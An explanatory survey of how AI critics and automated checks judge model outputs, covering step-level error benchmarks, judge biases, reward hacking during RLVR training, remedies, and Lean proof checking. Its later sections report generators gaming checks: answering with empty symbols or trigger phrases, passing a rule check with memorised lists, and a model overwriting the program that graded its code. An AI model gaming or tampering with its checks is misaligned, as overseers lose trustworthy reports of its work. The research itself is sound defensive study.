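Comparing answers with a key also doesn't check the reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions that reached the right final answer. The experts found a mistake in 3.5% of such solutions to school problems and 51.8% of such solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. An answer checker should accept all these solutions, including the flawed ones. That is fine for a user who needs only the final answer, but each flawed solution is a false positive for a user who needs a valid derivation.

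### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* tests whether a critic can find such mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions divided into steps, and the critic must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Later steps don't count because a step that follows correctly from an earlier error could be judged right or wrong.

One problem is to find a number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. The experts marked that step. The model applies the false rule consistently in the rest of the solution and arrives at cos 28°, but the correct value of *n* is 152.

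Three experts with doctoral-level training labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts until three agreed. They discarded the solutions on which three never agreed, about 30% of the total. The experts also had reference solutions, because they had hesitated over problems they didn't know how to solve.

The benchmark's score is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of flawless solutions that the critic accepts and *b* is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the right step. A critic that never reports an error has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it scores zero.

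In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. The breakdown in *GPRM* (2026) shows that weaker critics fail mainly at locating errors. On one set of olympiad problems, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 94.1% of flawless solutions but located the error in only 31.0% of flawed ones, while o1-mini accepted 95.6% and located the error in 80.2%. The comparison was published in November 2026 but still uses GPT-4o and o1-mini as its commercial baselines, so it is weak evidence about current models.

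*Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues' set of graded olympiad solutions, uses the same task with harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours grading them. The experts also marked a step as wrong if it relied on a result the proof had not justified. The table shows scores multiplied by 100. A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution.

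| Critic | *ProcessBench* | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |

Llama's score of 2.5 means that it accepted about 98% of the flawless proofs but located the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones. GPT-5 scored 89.5 at deciding whether a whole proof was correct, but was much worse at locating the first error. It would therefore be more useful for filtering proofs than for identifying what a generator should repair.

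Critics also do worse outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic, labelled in much the same way. Both process reward models and ordinary language models were markedly worse at detecting errors in these solutions than in mathematics. The process reward models tended to miss errors, while the language models tended to report errors that weren't there. Nearly all the process reward models had been trained only on mathematics.

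The most recent models have trouble finding mistakes in long agent tasks. *CatchBench* (2026) gave critics the records of failed runs and asked which step was the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 named the correct step 45.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the best method that used only the structure of the run. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also missed the correct step in about half the runs. The critics saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they may not have seen all the evidence.

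### Choosing the better answer

In other benchmarks, a critic sees several answers and must pick the best one. Scores on the original RewardBench were already high by 2024, and its successor, RewardBench 2, is harder. According to *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.2 on the original and 64.7 on RewardBench 2. Models from early 2025 did better on RewardBench 2. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77.2.

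Some of RewardBench 2's labels come from language models. The labels for factual questions, for example, depend partly on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. A critic from either model family would therefore be compared with judgments from its own family, so Kohli used the original RewardBench instead.

Features unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers, can affect a critic's choice. Kohli randomised which answer appeared as A and used a prompt that warned against favouring either position. All nine models he tested still leaned towards A. Randomising the order stops this bias from helping better or worse answers on average, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts. A user can detect an affected verdict by asking again with the answers swapped.

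In the checklist experiment, more than half of the AlpacaEval gain from training on Skywork's scores disappeared after adjusting for answer length.

A critic can accept an answer because it looks like a solution, even when it contains none. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tested critics on answers consisting only of a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase that often opens a piece of reasoning. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these empty answers, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%.

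Critics are also more likely to accept wrong answers that they generated themselves. In *Verification Mirage*, this happened even when the critics weren't told who had written each answer, so they were probably not favouring answers because they had written them. An answer plausible enough for a model to generate will probably also seem plausible when the same model checks it.

### Stronger generators make more convincing mistakes

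A critic's error rate also depends on which model generated the answer it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reading. They scored these judgments against an answer key that the critics didn't see. To compare generators fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once.

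Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Part of the difference may arise because this critic and the stronger generator are both Qwen models. But nearly all the critics accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators, and Zhou and colleagues found the same trend with reasoning models. Wrong answers from weak generators often contain contradictions or obvious mistakes, while those from strong generators tend to follow consistently from an early mistake.

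Harder problems mainly make critics reject more correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one critic rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Critics often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained a mistake in the critic's own solution.

A critic can help a weaker generator more than a stronger one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

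### Nine judges with two votes

Kohli's figure of about two effective votes comes from the correlation between the judges' errors. He gave each judge a 1 if it was wrong and a 0 if it was right on each of the 1,000 items, then calculated the correlation between these scores for each of the 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.391.

Suppose *k* judges make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation φ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*, whereas *n* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

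*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, *n* is 2.18. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

Kohli also simulated nine judges that had the same individual error patterns but erred independently. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for the best single judge. On the three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though a user would need trusted labels to know which judge was best. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by a standard statistical method for unreliable annotators, closed at most 11% of the gap.

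Some of the shared errors may arise because the models have a broader idea of contradiction than the annotators. On items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were calling two sentences contradictory, a label that the annotators gave to only 16.5% of items overall. But this can't explain everything, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where the task was to choose the better of two answers.

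Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lu and colleagues' advice to use a critic from another family could still be right, because they measured whether a critic shares the generator's mistakes, while Kohli measured whether critics make the same mistakes as each other.

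### What makes a critic more accurate

A stronger critic helps most on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a critic on these problems rose almost in line with its ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o as a critic improved results little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did. Today's critics and the generators they check are both far better than these models.

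Reasoning before judging helped greatly in mathematics. On *ProcessBench*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, compared with 49.3 for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. For Kohli's sentence pairs, however, written reasoning lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2% and made its members' errors more alike. Judging how one sentence bears on another involves no calculation that a model could redo to find a slip.

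Giving a critic the reference answer removes one major source of error, since the critic no longer has to rely on its own solution. The two models in the *TinyV* audit had the reference answers, and when they agreed that a rejected answer was correct, they were almost always right. But this method requires that someone already have the answer, which limits it to training problems and benchmarks.

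Repeated votes improve a verdict only to the extent that their errors differ, but disagreement helps identify less reliable verdicts. Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, compared with 63.1% for the majority when they were divided. A user could therefore send the divided cases to a person. But unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges were wrong in 9.1% of unanimous cases, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

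Tools give a critic evidence that it can't get by rereading. For example, OpenAI's code reviewer raised fewer false alarms when it ran the code. Training a critic also helps, even without labels for each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that critics trained this way scored 8 to 14 points higher on *ProcessBench* than language models prompted to judge. The results on science and logic suggest that the benefit of training on mathematics may not carry over to other subjects.

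#### Training a critic to judge and to help

A critic that gives feedback has to judge whether an answer is right and make suggestions that improve it. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can improve one of these abilities without the other. The method trains only the critic in its critique-and-revise loop.

They first rewarded the critic according to the result of the revision, in three ways:

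- 1 if the revised answer was correct, and 0 otherwise.
- The change in correctness, so that a repair earned 1 and spoiling a correct answer earned −1.
- 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong.

With the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. It rarely made a correct answer wrong, but it didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. Similar results are expected, because the two rewards differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critic can't change. The third reward is five times as large for repairing a wrong answer as for leaving a correct one alone. The critic trained with it repaired more answers but still made too many correct ones wrong. With all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either correct answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

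*Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the ground truth, regardless of what the generator does next. In the second, it receives a reward for a correct revision plus a weighted reward for a correct verdict, minus a penalty if it moves too far from the first-stage model. For Qwen2.5-7B, Xi and colleagues report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others. The method needs an answer key only during training.

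### What a fixed set can't measure

The most carefully labelled datasets leave out the most disputed cases. *ProcessBench* discarded about 30% of its solutions and *LSR-Ben* about 15%, mostly because the annotators couldn't agree. Users will still encounter such cases, and critics probably do worse on them than on the ones that remain.

An error rate also depends on the mix of outputs being checked. Neither of Qwen2.5-72B's two false positive rates would reliably predict its rate on outputs from a third generator.

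Training continuously changes the mix of outputs, favouring whatever the check accepts. A colon is a rare answer in a fixed set of ordinary outputs, so a critic that always accepts it could still score very well on that set. But a generator rewarded once for answering with a colon may do it again. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets, so these rates may understate the errors that a generator can exploit. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't reveal those errors, so measuring them would require labelling new outputs as training proceeds.

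## When the check becomes the training reward

A check that is rarely wrong on a fixed set of outputs can be a poor reward, because training makes the outputs that the check wrongly accepts more common. In one experiment, researchers made a critic more accurate and found that it became a worse reward.

### How training uses the verdicts

RLVR usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model generates a group of responses to the same problem, and the check gives each one a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The training software converts each reward into an advantage, (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the group's mean reward and *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

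Suppose the check accepts two responses out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. If one of the accepted responses is wrong, it still gets 1.73. On a harder problem, where the wrong response is the only one to pass, its advantage is 2.65. On an easy problem, where six correct responses also pass, its advantage is 0.38. The formula reinforces a false positive most strongly when correct responses are rare. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem, even if all eight are wrong.

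Training also exposes the check to far more outputs than a fixed test does. Suppose a generator writes a certain kind of worthless answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the check always accepts it. A fixed set of 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of containing such an answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs in which the generator wrote 8,192 outputs per step. In those runs, the worthless answer would appear almost once per step on average at first, and more often as training reinforced it.

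### A more accurate critic that made a worse reward

Huang and colleagues (not the group that tested self-correction in 2023) studied checks for mathematics problems with known answers. They first scored the checks on a fixed set of outputs, using GPT-4o's labels as ground truth. Those labels closely matched two people's judgments on a sample of 1,000.

When three rule-based programs accepted an answer, it was correct at least 99% of the time. But the simplest program, which mostly compares text, accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average. The two that can interpret mathematical notation accepted 92% and 93%. A typical mistake was rejecting 45° because the answer key had π/4. On science problems, all three accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger generators, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

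The team then used these checks to train Qwen2.5-7B. One run used only Math-Verify, one of the better programs. Another used a hybrid, in which a small critic with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked each answer that Math-Verify rejected, and an answer earned the reward if either check accepted it. On the fixed set, the hybrid accepted 96.8% of correct answers, compared with 93.5% for Math-Verify alone, while the share of accepted answers that were correct fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%.

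To improve the critic, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the critic recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. They also tested General-Verifier, a critic that another team had trained.

The table shows the generator's accuracy at the best point in each run. The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks, after training on two different sets of problems.

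| Check used in training | Mathematics, first set | Mathematics, second set | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Math-Verify, then the original critic | 57.3% | – | – |
| Math-Verify, then the fine-tuned critic | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Math-Verify, then General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The original critic raised accuracy by 2.3 points over Math-Verify alone but increased training time by 25.7%. The fine-tuned critic produced less than half of that gain, and on science problems it left the generator slightly worse than before training. These figures overstate the fine-tuned critic's performance, because they come from the best point in each run and its runs later deteriorated.

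After about 450 steps on the first set, the reward from the fine-tuned critic jumped, while GPT-4o's rating of the same generator's answers fell steeply. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. Math-Verify rejected these answers, but rejected answers went to the critic, whose acceptance was final.

### Why the fixed test missed the problem

The fixed set contained ordinary attempts at the problems. To score well on it, a critic has to recognise correct answers in unfamiliar notation and reject plausible wrong ones. A critic trained to do this may still accept an answer with no content.

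Huang and colleagues tested this weakness by writing 13 kinds of misleading answer for each of 471 problems. Fine-tuning had raised the critic's acceptance rate from 24% to 30% for empty symbols and from 22% to 35% for answers with a misleading opening. xVerify-3B, a critic that gives a verdict without written reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of each main kind.

xVerify-3B also held up in training. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and the generator's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, reached 21.7%. The best point of the run with Math-Verify alone had reached 15.3%, and the run with the original critic 20.4%.

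One explanation is that a misleading answer can influence a critic's written reasoning, which a critic that goes straight to a verdict doesn't produce. If the answer opens by asserting that it is correct, the reasoning may continue in the same direction and lead the critic to accept it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, since xVerify-3B is also twice as large as the fine-tuned critic and was trained on different data. General-Verifier writes out its reasoning and accepted 22% of the answers with misleading openings, yet the generator never exploited it in these runs.

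The critic's results on the misleading answers also did not reliably predict what happened in training. Fine-tuning had cut the critic's acceptance of meaningless text from 21% to 11%, but the generator still learned to exploit it with such text. The generator did not learn to exploit the original critic, even though that critic accepted meaningless text more often. A weakness does harm only if the generator finds it during training, and we can't tell from a list of test cases whether it will.

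### Random errors and errors a generator can learn

These critics differed in several ways at once. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of each kind of error. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. The researchers added one deliberate error to the program, used the altered program to train a model, and measured the model's accuracy with the exact check. Both models in the table got about 20% of answers right before training.

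| Error added to the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
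| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, even when the check accepted half of all wrong answers. Consistent false negatives also did little damage, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. In an extreme case, the check rejected every correct answer in English, so at first it gave almost no rewards. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic.

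Consistent false positives did far more harm. When the check tolerated an error of up to 10%, nearly every answer passed after about 50 steps, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. With a third model, which had already learned to follow instructions, a tolerance of one part in 10,000 was enough to stall progress, and larger tolerances made it worse. One of the answer checkers Xin audited also has a tolerance of one part in 10,000.

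The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the sum as before, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a computer program, followed by an invented result.

Egashira and colleagues measured whether a trigger tends to accompany correct or wrong answers by averaging the advantages that an exact check would give to outputs containing it. A negative average means the trigger tends to accompany wrong answers. They then trained a separate OLMo model with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. "Reason step by" had a negative average and appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training. The model rewarded for it learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to about 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar average but appeared in only 5.9%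 of outputs. The phrase disappeared as the model learned to solve the problems, and accuracy reached 89%. "To the result" was common and tended to accompany correct answers, and that model's accuracy stalled at 68%.

A check with fewer errors can even produce a less accurate model. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, the check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training. Yet the models ended up less accurate, apparently because the reward now pushed them consistently in one direction. The reliability of a trigger also matters. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, because a correct answer always earned the reward and a model that could do the sums gained more by answering correctly.

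Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a check's errors matters more than their rate. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the check reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, a critic tended to reward stock phrases, and 94% of the generator's outputs became one such phrase with no answer. In a third, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became dominant within about 170 steps. But some consistent errors were harmless. In one study, weak software tests accepted wrong programs and inflated the reward, but the generator did not learn to write more such programs, and its accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

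The error rate still matters. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards were wrong on 30% of questions, and random errors also lower the final result if training stops before the generator catches up. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used a Qwen model. In one of these, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. For that model, at least, a higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the check was good.

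### Programs have loopholes too

Rewarding the word "python" is an artificial mistake, but generators also exploit programs that work as intended. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program applied the rule to the trains in the problem and accepted it if every train got the right label. A list such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" also passes, although it contains no rule and can't classify a new train.

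To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. On the 250 hardest problems, GPT-5 nano passed the original check with a list 184 times, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting 59 times, and GPT-5 once. Some lists looked more like rules, for example "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 3_1". Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to disguise their lists. The outputs alone aren't enough to establish this, because the models may have written lists that way simply because the instructions asked for a rule.

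The eight models that, as far as is known, had not gone through RLVR produced no lists. Neither did two of the three OLMo models that had, so the comparison is only suggestive. A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one rewarded by the original check and the other by a check that used the renamed trains. With the original check, the reward began to exceed the score on renamed trains after about 250 steps, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renamed trains, there was almost no gap.

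Developers can look for such loopholes before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) does this by fuzzing, or running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote faulty checkers with mistakes a busy programmer might make. They accepted 83% of the wrong outputs in mathematics, 56% in code and 87% in structured requests to other software. Stricter versions accepted none of the same outputs.

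Adding the fixes one at a time showed how much each reduced the false positive rate. The faulty mathematics checker accepted any answer in which the right number came first. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut its false positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison eliminated the remaining false positives. The faulty code checker accepted a program that only printed the expected text. Requiring the function to return the right value cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

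Ray also shows that a stricter checker can leave more outputs unparsed. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 outputs that Ray classed as wrong, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them, but it could parse only 76% of all outputs, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A third program rejected all 80 faulty requests it received, but only because it could not parse any of them, so a perfect score in fuzzing can be meaningless. Ray did not train a language model, and the stricter checkers were perfect only on the faults Ray had thought to include.

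### Seven faulty checks and an exact one

Some loopholes ruin training and others do nothing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the dangerous ones can be identified in advance. The experiments used access rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the request's target. The model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The score rewards citing all the features needed for the decision and no irrelevant ones.

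The model scored 0.731 before RLVR. The researchers then trained it with the exact program and with seven faulty checks, and used the exact program to score every result. Where the table shows two figures, they come from separate runs.

| Check used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Program with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Program that can't distinguish some similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
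| Critic that reads the explanation | 0.865 |
| Program that misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Program that checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Program that checks only for missing features | 0.692 |
| Program that checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last two programs have no penalty for irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one case it cited eight features when three were enough. At the end of one run, the last program gave an average score of 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. With the program that checks only the decision, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps, because its decisions were almost always right from the start and every response in a group earned the same reward.

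Random misreading did more damage here than random errors did in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. When each of ten features has a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of explanations contain at least one error. With a 5% error rate per feature, the true score still reached 0.821.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each check pairs of explanations and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. The program that checks whether the cited features settle the decision did this 21% of the time, and the program that checks only the decision did it 50% of the time, no better than chance. They also recorded whether each check scored explanations too high or too low on average. The damage from training was roughly proportional to the share of pairs ranked wrongly multiplied by the share of training steps that taught the model anything. For the same value of this product, checks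 that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as checks that scored too low. Scoring too high may reward a bad habit that the model can learn, while scoring too low mostly withholds rewards from good answers.

Ten further runs with other software and models reproduced the direction of the effect but not its size. Training with the program that checks whether the features settle the decision always gave a lower true score than training with the exact program, though in three runs the difference was within the margin of error. The loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for why it was smaller. All the models were small, and the critic had only one training run. Still, the critic did as well as the exact program and much better than several faulty programs, so replacing a critic with a program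 does not automatically make a reward safer.

### What the remedies cost

A hybrid of a program and a critic recovers correct answers that the program rejects. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points this way, and Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points with TinyV, a small critic that added only 6% to the time per step. But a hybrid also lets through every wrong answer that the critic accepts, so it suits cases where the program rejects many correct answers and the critic has proved hard to fool.

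Hardening a checking program closes known loopholes, often with little effort. Helff and colleagues only had to rename the trains. In other work that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated process repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, and stricter checks on agents that use software tools cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases without reducing the success rate. But each new task needs its own search for loopholes, and overly strict requirements bring back false negatives.

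Developers can also retrain a critic on the outputs that fooled it. In one study in the survey, this reduced false positives during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained critics accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers would need to keep retraining the critic. The study tested only one pairing of generator and critic.

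Occasional use of a trusted check can help even when nobody knows what the loophole is. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with the exact one at regular intervals. Doing so once every ten steps restored most of the learning that had stalled. With the "python" trigger, the exact check had to provide the reward every second step to prevent a collapse. The models usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

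Another method is to audit a sample of the accepted outputs. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits according to a set of rules, and checked its answers with a program that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary RLVR, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

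They then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers. Their method adjusts the model to make the wrong answers found in the audit less likely, but removes any part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. This shifts probability from accepted wrong answers to accepted correct ones. With this correction, 95.2% of answers were correct, close to the 97.2% they got by auditing every accepted answer.

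That is the largest improvement from any of these remedies, but it comes from an artificial task in which the audits were always right. Auditing could also take a lot of work. In a run with 8,192 outputs per step, half of them accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would take about 1,000 labels per step, which only a slower program or a stronger critic could provide. Detecting a problem takes much less work. Huang and colleagues noticed the collapse by having GPT-4o grade 1,000 outputs at intervals, which would have let them stop the run and return to an earlier version of the generator.

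Some methods instead correct the training calculation for a known error rate. They have worked against random errors, but according to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested them against errors that a generator can learn to exploit. Only seven of the 58 studies tested any defence against exploitable false positives during training.

### Can a generator game a verifiable reward?

Some researchers have argued that verifiable rewards make reward hacking impossible or nearly so. Gupta and Joshi cite two examples. Srivastava and Aggarwal argue in a survey that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, and a paper on a training method called PRIME describes exact comparison with an answer key as unhackable.

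The argument is right about a program that rewards only outputs that meet all of its users' needs, because a model can't earn that reward with a bad output. Comparing a short mathematical answer with a correct key comes close to this, if users want only the answer. In Huang and colleagues' training run with Math-Verify alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and Math-Verify's errors were mainly rejections of correct answers.

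A generator may still be able to game other programs. A compiler confirms only that code follows the rules of a programming language, so the code may still do the wrong thing. A proof checker likewise certifies only the formal statement it receives. The program in the train experiment applied its rules correctly, yet a model learned to pass it without finding what the researchers wanted.

A generator that can edit files may also be able to change the check itself. In one experiment in the survey, Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, could overwrite the program that graded its code. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another experiment, two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests without being shown how. Keeping the grading program where the generator can't write to it would prevent this tampering, but the generator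 could still exploit loopholes in the program's rules.

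## Mathematical proofs: model review and the Lean proof checker

Mathematicians can check a proof with a program, such as Lean, or with a model-based critic. Lean is close to a sound verifier for any statement that can be written in its language. A critic can read a proof in ordinary prose, as a journal's referee does. In 2026 AI models produced proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them, so both kinds of check had to work on real research.

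*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

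### What the kernel checks

Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. It represents a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If somebody applies the function to a proof of C instead, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the expression. People and models usually write shorter instructions, which another part of Lean, the elaborator, expands into full expressions. A mistake in the elaborator can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the elaborator produces.

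The kernel also checks that a statement is well formed, but it can't tell whether the statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. With its variables renamed, Buzzard's Lean version is:

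```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Here ∀ means "for every" and ℕ is the set of natural numbers. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because a false statement can be well formed. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the final theorem in Anthropic's proof, which avoids the problem by requiring all three numbers to be above zero.

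Anyone who tried to prove Buzzard's statement would have discovered the mistake, because Lean would have accepted no proof of it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the statement had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would have been trivially true, with a very short proof, because no number meets both conditions. The kernel would have correctly accepted that proof, but the proof would have shown nothing about Fermat's equation.

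### Four questions about Lean code

Buzzard recommends four questions to ask before treating Lean code as proof of a theorem, especially if an AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website that publishes machine-checked results, summarises them along these lines:

1. Does the Lean statement match the written one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
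4. Does a second kernel agree?

The second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files.

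The third question matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof. Most Lean mathematics rests on three standard axioms, but an author could add the desired theorem as another axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The keyword `sorry` has a similar effect because it stands in for a missing proof. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem.

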